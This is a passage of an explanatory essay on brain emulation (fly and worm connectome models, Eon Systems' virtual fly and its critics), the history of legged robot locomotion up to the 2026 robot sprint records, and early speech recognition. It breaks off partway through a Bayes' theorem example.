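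Experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, or 84% when the large screen of 106 neuron types is excluded. The model failed to predict that a neuron called Phantom triggers feeding. In a living fly, Phantom probably does this by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which probably works through neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry signals between cells. When the researchers disrupted neuropeptide processing in Usnea, the flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced.

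Given Cao's account of chemical signalling, we would expect failures like the one with Usnea. But a model with almost no chemistry still got most of these predictions right, so the fly's feeding and grooming reflexes depend less on the missing details than one might have expected. Both reflexes are brief responses to a simple stimulus. The model leaves out hunger, learning and hormones, and Shiu and colleagues don't trust its exact firing rates, so it is much weaker evidence about how a fly behaves over several hours.

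### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, grooming itself and eating, beside a display of brain activity. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and hoped eventually to simulate a human one.

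The company's technical post is more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work as joining existing brain models to an existing model of the fly's body. The program repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The brain model calculates the next 15 milliseconds of activity.
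3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and converts their activity into simple instructions, such as to turn, speed up or groom.
4. Separate controllers move the virtual body for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses.

The brain model selected an action but didn't coordinate the legs. Walking controllers did that, and developers had already trained them to imitate real flies. In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, coordinates the legs. It has at least 15,000 neurons and was missing from the model. A fly also has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, but Eon Systems used only a handful and manually set how strongly each of those affected the body. The team described the model's visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the virtual fly did.

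*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video by making the fly groom when there was dust, feed when there was sugar and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the virtual world may have been so simple that there was only one correct action at each moment. These criticisms apply to the video, not to Shiu's earlier experiments, which showed that signals from sugar and dust reach the right outputs in the brain model. The video adds little to that evidence about the fly's brain.

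*The digital sphinx* (2026), by Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues, shows that lifelike walking is poor evidence of a lifelike brain. The team linked a network based on a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body, using artificial networks trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Reviewers noted that the team had not tried the same training with shuffled or random wiring, and that a worm's circuits produce crawling rhythms that might also be useful for walking. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any network would work.

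The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used the fly's connectome as the fixed structure of a trained controller. Success with such a design is evidence about the fly's wiring only to the extent that other wiring does worse after the same training.

The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon Systems also used reinforcement learning to connect the brain to the body, which conflicts with the company's statement that it chose the connections by hand. The company had not released the code for this part when the video came out. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the result was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

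### A map with the nerve cord attached

Later models will be able to include the missing nerve cord. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, joined through an intact neck, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count 125 million connections and call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

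Researchers can now follow a path of connected neurons through one animal from the eyes to the legs. Modellers could use a map of these connections to try to move each leg through the nerve cord's own wiring, which would be a much better test than steering a controller that can already walk. The map shows which neurons connect, but modellers also need to know how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds.

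### Why nobody has fully emulated a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, in 1986 after 15 years of work. Forty years later, there is still no full emulation of the worm, mainly because the map leaves out so much. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several of these gaps.

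Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons. To do so they have to cut through its tough outer layer and hold it still, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time. Many of its neurons also signal without ordinary spikes, so the integrate-and-fire model doesn't suit them.

Where signals go is also hard to predict from the wiring. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated individual neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, and as of 2025 no simulation of it included them. The wiring also varies between worms. White's map combined parts of several worms, and 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections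 can differ between two worms of the same age.

Recording all the neurons at once would help, but the worm bends and squirms, which makes individual cells hard to follow. One of the largest sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the head, roughly half the worm's total, in sessions of 16 minutes. The recordings captured 1.7 images a second, too few to show fast changes.

Modellers have still made some progress. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its simulated nerves sent signals to the body without receiving any sensory feedback. BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its developers could check only five neurons against electrical recordings, and they adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity looked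 right. A model fitted this way could behave like the worm for different reasons, which would make it a simulation and not an emulation.

Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) ignored the biology and trained artificial networks to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 animals. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The team estimated that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

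The worm is evidence against the view that a connectome is nearly sufficient for an emulation. It is only weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because people could measure the missing quantities. Gal Haspel and colleagues (2023) proposed systematically stimulating each neuron to work out how every neuron responds, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, across all species.

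### From the fly to the human brain

Work on larger brains is less advanced. The table shows the progress for each animal, using mostly Zanichelli and colleagues' September 2025 survey, with the fly entry updated to 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Largest recordings of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | About half the neurons |
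| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 in the brain | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Most of the brain, but without separating every cell |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | 61 to 99 billion in the brain | One cubic millimetre, with only 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny areas, in patients |

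Speed of calculation is probably not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of one mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million arithmetic operations a second, a range that covers neurons modelled as a single point or as five connected compartments. As a rough illustration, 86 billion neurons at that rate would need

86 × 10⁹ × 0.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at the low end, and

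86 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ at the high end.

The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. The illustration assumes that a human neuron is no harder to model than a mouse neuron and simple neuron models are good enough. If every neuron needed a seven-layer network like Beniaguev's, the total would be far higher.

Memory is a tighter limit. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, the combined memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest graphics chips of 2025.

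Those chips would then have to exchange spikes, and the speed of the connections between them, or interconnect, would limit the whole machine. If each neuron fired four times a second, the average researchers assume when estimating the energy use of a rodent's cortex, the neurons would produce about 340 billion spikes a second. Each spike would have up to ten thousand destinations, many of them on other chips. A chip that finishes its own arithmetic in time may still have to wait for spikes from other chips. The wait depends partly on which neurons share a chip, and nobody can plan that well without an accurate connectome.

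Research teams have already used large groups of graphics chips to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain. The teams were testing what the hardware could handle. They used simplified neurons, and they had no human connectome to work from because nobody had mapped one.

Collecting the data is the hardest part of copying a brain. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would still cost about $7 billion and a human brain more than $8 trillion. Images of one human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 trillion gigabytes. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years to map a mouse brain, so Eon Systems' plan to emulate one within two years looks very optimistic.

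A map of a mouse or human brain would have the same gaps as the worm's, and activity would be much harder to record. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, let alone every spike. Many different settings of a model often fit even a good recording, so researchers also need to disturb particular neurons and measure the effect. Having both the wiring and the activity of the same individual helps. Such data are rare, but Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset for a young zebrafish.

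Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of activity in a living mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Mapping is less constrained because preserved tissue can stay under a microscope as long as needed. They therefore propose studying worms, flies and young zebrafish in enough detail to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour. Modellers could then use those findings to fill in the activity that nobody can record in a mouse or a person.

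## How did machines come to walk and run?

Eon Systems' virtual fly relied on ready-made controllers, rather than its brain model, to coordinate its legs as it walked. Most builders of legged robots have likewise treated walking as a problem of forces, timing and balance, without trying to copy a nervous system. They worked on the problem for decades. In the 1970s a walking robot could take most of a minute to make one step, and in 2015 some of the world's best still fell over while opening doors. In August 2026 a two-legged robot ran 100 metres faster than any person ever has.

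### Why legs are hard to balance on

A person standing on one foot is much less stable than a parked car, because the base is only the size of a shoe and the centre of mass, the average position of the body's mass, is nearly a metre above it. The foot can push on the ground but can't pull on it, so once the body tips too far, the ankle can't bring it back. Walking is harder still, because a leg that swings freely at one moment carries the whole body at the next, and the impact of landing changes the speed of the joints almost instantly.

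*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adds that engineers cannot specify in advance which points of a robot will touch the ground, that mathematical models of robots are often inaccurate, and that sensors and layers of software introduce noise and delay.

Delay does so much harm because a walker falls faster the further it leans. Engineers often model a walker as an inverted pendulum, a single mass on top of a weightless leg, like a broom balanced on a palm. If the mass stays at height h, gravity accelerates it away from the foot at g/h times its horizontal distance from the foot, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With the mass at 0.9 metres, a lean soon doubles about every fifth of a second, so a controller that reacts a tenth of a second late has to correct a lean about 40% larger than the one it measured.

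The same model shows where to step in order to stop. A moving body slows down as it approaches the foot in front of it and speeds up again once it has passed. It comes to rest directly above the foot only if the approach uses up exactly the speed it had:

½v² = ½(g/h)d², so d = v/√(g/h)

Here v is the body's speed and d is how far ahead of the centre of mass the foot lands. If the body moves at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, √(9.81/0.9) is about 3.3 and d is about 0.30 metres. Engineers call this landing point the capture point, and *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020) traces the idea to Jerry Pratt and colleagues (2006). *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same formula to calculate how hard a push a robot can withstand.

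If the foot in this example lands 2 centimetres short, the body passes over it and a second later is about 26 centimetres beyond it and accelerating. In practice a walker corrects the mistake with another step. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) describes how the capture point determines what a robot must do after a push. If the point lies within the area its feet cover, the robot can recover without stepping. If the point lies outside that area, the robot has to step, and if it is beyond the leg's reach, one step won't be enough. At 11 metres per second, a sprinter's speed, the formula puts the point more than 3 metres ahead.

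### Walking without tipping

The earliest walking robots avoided momentum by moving slowly enough to keep their centre of mass over the supporting foot throughout each step. A robot walking this way can stop at any moment and remain standing. Engineers call this static walking. WABOT-1, which Ichiro Kato's group completed at Waseda University in Tokyo in 1973, used it and took about 45 seconds per step. Static walking cannot be made much faster, because momentum keeps a fast-moving body going after its legs stop.

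Miomir Vukobratović, an engineer in Belgrade, began to work out a less restrictive rule in the late 1960s. The ground presses on the whole sole of a foot, but its combined push has the same effect as a single force at one point, the zero-moment point. As long as this point stays inside the edges of the sole, the foot remains flat. At the edge, the foot starts to tip. For the pendulum model the position of the point is

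x_ZMP = x − (h/g)a,

where x is the position of the centre of mass and a is its forward acceleration. With the mass at 0.9 metres, an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared puts the point 9 centimetres behind the centre of mass. If the centre of mass is above the middle of a foot 25 centimetres long, the robot can accelerate at up to about 1.4 metres per second squared before the foot tips back onto its heel.

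A planner can use this rule to calculate a whole walk in advance, including poses the robot could not hold if it stopped. Honda, which had worked on walking machines since 1986, used the method in ASIMO, a 120-centimetre robot it presented in 2000. ASIMO walked smoothly, climbed stairs and later ran. But it needed flat feet, and its motors constantly had to keep the joints close to the planned path. The plan also assumed a known floor, so an unexpected bump could make it useless. People, by contrast, roll from heel to toe and spend part of each step tipping forwards over the edge of a foot.

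### Raibert's hopping machines

Marc Raibert took the opposite approach in the 1980s, at Carnegie Mellon University and then at MIT. He built machines that could not stand still at all. The best known had a single springy leg and had to keep hopping to stay up. Raibert found that he could control it with three nearly separate rules:

1. To control height, push off harder or more gently while the foot is on the ground.
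2. To control posture, turn the body about the hip while the foot is on the ground and can't slide.
3. To control speed, choose where to place the foot before it lands.

The rule for speed places the foot ahead of the hip by

vT/2 + k(v − v_target),

where T is the time the foot spends on the ground and k is a constant that the engineer adjusts. Suppose the machine moves at 2 metres per second and each contact lasts 0.2 seconds. Placing the foot 20 centimetres ahead keeps the speed steady, because the body spends half of the contact behind the foot and half in front. If the target is 1.5 metres per second and k is 0.05 seconds, the foot goes 2.5 centimetres further forward and the machine slows down.

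None of this requires a planned path. The machine measures its speed on each hop and corrects it on the next. Raibert extended the rules to machines with two and four legs. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) treats these demonstrations as the start of forty years of research. The demonstrations showed that simple rules could keep a moving machine balanced. But the machines drew their power through hoses and cables and ran on laboratory floors, and the rules did not help them choose footholds among rocks.

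### Walking down a slope with no computer

Tad McGeer showed in *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990) that some walking needs no control system. He built a two-legged machine without motors, sensors or a computer and set it going down a gentle slope. Each leg swung forward like a pendulum, landed, and then supported the machine while the other leg swung. The machine lost some energy each time a foot landed and regained it by moving down the slope. When a step was slightly too long or too short, the mechanics of the next few steps reduced the error. The lengths of the legs, the distribution of their weight and the curve of the feet did what a controller would otherwise have to do.

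The body performs part of walking by itself, so a description that mentions only commands from a controller, such as a brain, is incomplete.

Steven Collins and colleagues added small motors to such machines so that they could walk on level ground, as described in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005). The paper compares energy use by the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance. This is about 0.2 for a person. It was also about 0.2 for a robot from Cornell University, counting all the energy drawn from its batteries, while the paper estimates 3.2 for ASIMO. Moving 70 kilograms one kilometre takes about 137 kilojoules at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 3.2.

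ASIMO therefore used so much energy largely because of how it walked. Motors and batteries did not have to be sixteen times less efficient than muscles fuelled by food. But ASIMO could turn, stop and climb stairs, while the Cornell robot could do little except walk forwards on a smooth floor, and a modest shove would knock it down.

### BigDog and the falls of 2015

Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992, and in 2005 it built BigDog, a four-legged robot designed to carry loads for soldiers. A petrol engine powered its hydraulic legs, which moved when a pump forced oil into cylinders. BigDog climbed wooded slopes, walked through snow, and stayed upright after slipping on ice or being kicked. Hydraulics are powerful for their weight, as Ha and colleagues explain, but they are expensive and need specialists to maintain them. They also make smoke and noise, and Hwangbo and colleagues note that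 engineers usually can't make such robots lighter than about 40 kilograms.

Software was the other difficulty. Engineers wrote separate routines for each phase of a step, reflexes for slips and stumbles, and rules for switching between them. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) explains why these controllers became hard to maintain. A switch might depend on a threshold for detecting that a foot had touched the ground, and mud, snow or plants could make that threshold unreliable. Engineers had to add more rules for every new kind of ground.

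An early attempt to replace hand-written rules had limited success. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave every team in its Learning Locomotion programme the same small four-legged robot, LittleDog. When the programme ended in 2009, four of the six teams had completed the challenge satisfactorily, but Ha and colleagues found that learning made up only a small part of the software.

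DARPA then held a contest for rescue robots, prompted by the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. At the final in California in June 2015, 23 robots had up to an hour to drive a car, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators guided them over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. Many robots fell, some while reaching for a door handle, and only one that fell got up without help. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, avoided much of the risk of falling because it could kneel and roll on wheels.

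Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, who had competed, later traced many of the falls to operators' mistakes rather than to a failure of balance. The falls still show how little the robots could do to save themselves when something went wrong.

### How a robot learns to walk in a simulator

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rules with trial and error. A legged robot is a bad place to do the trials, because it breaks when it falls and may need weeks or months of practice. Researchers therefore let a simulated robot do the falling and transfer the result to a real one. Hwangbo and colleagues did this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, with 12 motorized joints. Their training loop ran as follows:

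1. An artificial neural network, the controller, receives the simulated robot's position and speed and the recent history of its joints. It outputs a target position for each joint.
2. A second network predicts the turning force that each real motor would produce in response.
3. A physics program applies those forces, works out how the feet meet the ground, and calculates the robot's next position and speed.
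4. A formula written by the researchers gives the result a score, or reward. The robot scores well for moving at the commanded speed and loses points for faults such as jerky commands.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the controller so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely, and the loop begins again.

The algorithm maximizes the expected value of a sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ were 0.99, a reward 100 steps away would count for about 37% of its value. Because later rewards count, a lunge that gains speed now and causes a fall a moment later gets a low total.

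The simulated robot made about a quarter of a billion moves in roughly four hours, on a personal computer with one graphics chip. But it could learn to exploit an error in the simulation and then fail in the real world. One way Hwangbo and colleagues dealt with this was to train on 30 versions of the robot. They varied the masses of the parts at random by up to 15% and moved the joints and centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. A controller that works on all of these versions is likely to work on the real robot, which differs from the design drawings by similar amounts.

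They also measured the real motors instead of writing equations for them, because ANYmal's joints contain springs and commands reach them after delays that are hard to model. The team moved the legs for less than four minutes, recorded over a million measurements, and used them to train the motor network. Controllers trained with an idealized motor, or with a motor model that the team had tuned by hand for over a week, could not take one step on the real robot without falling.

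With the motor network, the controller worked on the real robot without further training. ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record, and at ordinary speeds it followed commands more accurately than with the best earlier controller. A separately trained controller got the robot to its feet from all nine awkward positions the team tried, including one almost upside down. People still had to design the reward, which took about two days for walking and a week for getting up. Each network could perform only one skill, and the team tested them on flat ground.

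### Mud that nobody simulated

Lee and colleagues took ANYmal outdoors. Their controller used no cameras or foot sensors, only measurements of the joints and of the body's own movement. Training such a controller directly on rough ground failed, so they trained two networks. The first, the "teacher", received information no real robot has, such as the exact shape and slipperiness of the ground under each foot. The second, the "student", learned to produce the same actions from the recent history of the robot's joints. If a foot stops earlier than it should, for example, that history contains evidence of a step in the way.

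The training terrain became harder as the controller improved. The program kept selecting slopes, steps and hills that the simulated robot could cross between 50% and 90% of the time.

All of this simulated ground was rigid, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, moss, bushes and running water. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud. The earlier hand-designed controller averaged about 0.20 on both, fell often and could not get through thick vegetation. In an underground DARPA contest, two robots completed four one-hour missions without a fall. When a foot got trapped, they lifted it higher on the next step, a reflex that nobody had programmed.

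The two ANYmal projects give a practical answer to how much detail a copy needs, a question that also troubles people who model brains. The projects needed an accurate model of the robot's motors and their delays, but not of the physics of mud.

The robot could not see, so it had to feel its way and walked cautiously. Lee and colleagues admit that it would have walked off a cliff if told to. It had also learned only one gait, the trot.

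### From four legs to two

Better motors helped as much as better training. Older electric robots needed high-ratio gearboxes to get enough force from their motors, and friction in the gears kept a push on the foot from turning the motor, so the leg couldn't yield when it hit the ground. Ha and colleagues describe how newer motors, strong enough to work with little gearing, let engineers control joint force directly through the electric current and helped legs absorb impacts. Cheap robots with these motors then let many more laboratories test their controllers.

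Running on two legs leaves less time for correction, and the reward is harder to write because many ugly or damaging ways of moving can reach the right speed for a while. One remedy is to give the robot a human example. In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) adjusted a single recorded human run to the limits of a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, and generated a library of running motions from it. They rewarded the robot for both following these motions and keeping to the commanded speed. It reached 3.3 metres per second, ran for hundreds of metres outdoors and steered around obstacles.

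Sprinting is harder to teach in this way because few recordings of human sprinters suit a robot's body. In *SPRINT*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that needed little such data and got the G1 running at 6 metres per second. Turning at these speeds is also difficult. *Push the Limit* (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid to turn while sprinting, tested the turns in simulation, and then timed the real robot over 100 metres on an athletics track.

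### The races of 2025 and 2026

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Only 6 of the 21 entrants finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), and the fastest, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later Lightning, a robot made by the phone company Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It averaged about 7 metres per second, compared with 2.2 for the 2025 winner.

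Times in the 100 metres fell just as abruptly, but sources disagree on the winning time in 2025. *This humanoid robot can almost run as fast as a human sprinter* (Jacobs, 2026) gives 21.50 seconds, and *China hosts the first world humanoid robot games with record-breaking performances* (Tech Edition) gives 33.71. Global Times (2026) puts the best time of that year at just over 12 seconds.

The scoring rules explain most of the confusion. The organizers multiplied the times of robots that ran without remote control by 0.8. Huanqiu's *人形机器人,更快更高更强* (2025), a People's Daily article, reports that a Unitree H1 crossed the line first but Tiangong Ultra won with an adjusted time of 21.5 seconds. Tiangong Ultra's actual time must have been about 21.5/0.8 = 26.9 seconds. Yu's *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (2025) reports that the two H1s, both under remote control, took 22.08 and 24.53 seconds,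 and that H1s had run close to 20 seconds in the semi-finals. The 33.71 seconds comes from the 100-metre obstacle race, according to GMT8 Press' *World Humanoid Robot Games In-Depth*. The 12 seconds fits none of the detailed results and is probably a mistake. The fastest robots of 2025 therefore needed about 20 seconds, roughly twice as long as the best human sprinters.

At the second games, in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39 seconds on the opening day, 8.86 three days later and 8.64 in the final. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) lists the robot's other track records, which appear below with the half-marathon.

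| Distance | Best robot time in 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 2 min 21.6 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s without remote control, 48 min 19 s with it | 57 min 20 s |

### What the robots could not do

The sprinters could not stop. Several, including the champion, ran into a padded barrier that the organizers had put only a few metres past the finish line, and staff used fire extinguishers on machines that were sparking. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that almost all of the finalists left on stretchers. At 11.6 metres per second, the average speed of the winning run, the pendulum formula puts the capture point roughly 3.5 metres ahead, so a robot has to shed its speed over many steps, each with a large impact.

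The robots' bodies were also specialized. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst, told Live Science that the builders had removed joints from the arms, hips and ankles and left off the hands. This made the robots lighter and moved the remaining weight closer to the body, which made the limbs easier to swing. Unlike these robots, human sprinters have hands they can use for other tasks, such as opening doors, though building hands is a separate problem from building legs.

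Lightning had help in the half-marathon. Its makers gave it 95-centimetre legs modelled on those of elite runners, and a liquid-cooling system to keep its motors from overheating. Near the end it hit a barricade and fell, and people helped it up. SA Instrumentation & Control's *Humanoid robots are moving faster* (2026) adds that the organizers had mapped the course in advance, that a support team followed the robot, and that robots in the race could change batteries in about 10 seconds. A human runner can drink during a race but can't replace the body's whole energy supply.

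About 40% of the entrants navigated the course themselves, according to Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026), and people steered the rest by remote control. The robot that finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds had a human driver. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that the organizers multiplied the times of steered robots by 1.2, which raised this one to about 58 minutes and left Lightning as champion. The faster time is still an achievement in locomotion, because a person with a handset can choose a robot's direction but can't place its feet several times a second. However, it isn't evidence that a robot could find its own way at that speed.

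Specialists disagree about how significant the records are. Walter considers locomotion "mostly solved". Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the half-marathon reflected the quality of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any major scientific advance. Both can be right, because the main ideas for controlling the legs were several years old and the changes between the two races were partly in motors, cooling and batteries. Walter's view fits prepared tracks better than rough ground, since the robots that crossed mud in 2020 moved at a third of a metre per second.

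### What engineers took from animals

Only two years before the robots' sprint record, Samuel Burden, Maxwell Donelan and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies and found that in almost all cases robots could not outrun animals, as CU Boulder (2024) reported. In University of Washington's *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024), Burden writes that the animals' advantage must lie in how their parts fit together, not in the parts themselves. The races of 2026 made the review's finding out of date for human runners on a flat track, but not for the fastest animals. A cheetah named Sarah ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds at Cincinnati Zoo in 2012.

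Robot builders borrowed more than legs from animals. The simple model of a runner as a mass on a spring came from studies of animals, and passive walkers swing their legs much as people do. Many robots of the 2000s used central pattern generators, networks that produce a repeating rhythm without a rhythmic input, like the circuit in a lobster's stomach. Ha and colleagues note that this built-in structure limits the movements a robot can make, but learned controllers can still include some of it. Lee's controller, for example, began with a stepping rhythm of 1.25 cycles a second, which the network could speed up, slow down or override. Olkin's robot learned from a recording of a person.

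The materials and most of the method did not come from animals. These robots have electric motors or hydraulic cylinders instead of muscles, and chips instead of nerves. ANYmal's controller was trained in a way no young animal could be, in a simulation that ran about a thousand times faster than real time and used 30 slightly different bodies. None of the robots contains a neuron, so controlling legs does not require neurons, even over mud and loose stones.

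Some of the resemblance to animals also arose without copying. Hwangbo and colleagues never specified a gait, but the network they trained to follow commands produced a trot, the diagonal pattern common in four-legged animals. Trotting probably suits the mechanics of moving on four legs, whatever the legs are made of. Another network, trained for top speed, produced an uneven trot with long periods in the air, which is uncommon in nature.

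## How did machines come to recognise speech?

Speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text, took decades to develop, as did walking robots. Engineers had equations for a falling body long before they built a robot that could walk, but they had none that turned the sound of a sentence into its words. Speech recognition began to work well only after engineers relied less on hand-written rules and had machines estimate probabilities from recordings.

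### Why speech is hard to transcribe

Spoken words usually run together, without the spaces that separate printed words. The short silences in a recording often fall inside words, for example while the lips close for the p in "spy". "A stuffy nose" and "a stuff he knows" can sound almost identical, so a listener has to work out where each word begins as well as which word it is.

Sounds also change with the sounds around them, because the mouth gets ready for the next sound early. Most people round their lips during the s of "sue" but not during the s of "see", so the two s sounds differ. In casual talk whole sounds disappear, and "did you eat yet" may shrink to something like "jeet yet". The same word comes out differently from a child, from someone with a cold and from a speaker with another accent. A microphone also picks up traffic, echoes and other people's voices.

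Listeners use what they know to fill gaps in what they hear. Someone who hears a friend complain of a stuffy nose doesn't consider the similar-sounding "stuff he knows", because that would make no sense. So it was reasonable to suspect that a machine would have to understand speech before it could transcribe it.

### Audrey and Pierce's letter

In 1952 three engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, built Audrey, a machine that recognised spoken digits. The mouth and throat amplify certain frequencies of the voice, which differ from vowel to vowel. Audrey tracked two of these frequencies through each digit and compared the result with ten stored patterns. Once the engineers had adjusted it to one person's voice, it got at least 97% of digits right if the speaker paused between them. It did much worse with other speakers. EBSCO's *Speech Recognition Machines Master One Thousand Words* recounts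 that Audrey still raised interest in hands-free communication. But stored patterns were a poor basis for larger systems, because a word's pattern changes with the speaker and the neighbouring words.

John Pierce, a senior Bell Labs engineer, attacked the whole field in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to an acoustics journal in October 1969. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline" (quoted in KubeDojo, *The DARPA SUR Program*). He wrote that general-purpose recognition seemed far away and that special-purpose recognition was severely limited (abstract reproduced in IEEE, 2021).

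Pierce also argued that a general-purpose recognizer would need roughly the intelligence and knowledge of language of a native speaker. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarizes his reasoning. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English can't, because the native speaker hears no more but guesses better. According to Furui, the letter halted speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until Fumitada Itakura, a visiting engineer from the Japanese company NTT, restarted it.

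### Harpy's thousand words

Despite the letter, the American government agency DARPA, then called ARPA, began a five-year programme in 1971 to build a system that could take in connected sentences from several cooperative speakers. The system was to have a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of the sentences.

Harpy, built by Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and correctly interpreted about 95% of test sentences. Lowerre had combined every permitted sentence into a single network of about 15,000 states, each representing a short stretch of sound. Harpy searched for the path through the network that best matched the recording. At every step it kept only the paths that scored close to the best one so far, a method now called beam search.

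Harpy relied heavily on its grammar, which limited speakers to asking about a collection of documents and allowed only about 33 possible next words at a typical point in a sentence. It was the kind of special-purpose system that Pierce had described, and could not have been used to dictate a letter. When the programme ended in 1976, ARPA did not fund the follow-up that researchers had hoped for.

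### Choosing the most probable words

Harpy's network came partly from Dragon, an earlier system by James Baker, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Baker and a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek treated recognition as a guess under uncertainty. Their rule was to choose the words W that maximize

P(sound given W) × P(W).

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say W in the first place. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, by which

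P(W given sound) = P(sound given W) × P(W) / P(sound).

The left side is what a transcriber wants to know. The rule omits P(sound) because it is the same for every candidate W and so can't affect which one is most probable.

Suppose that a recording fits "I have a stuff he knows" slightly better than "I have a stuffy nose", with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002. Suppose also that people say the sensible sentence once in 10 million sentences and the other once in 10 billion. The products are

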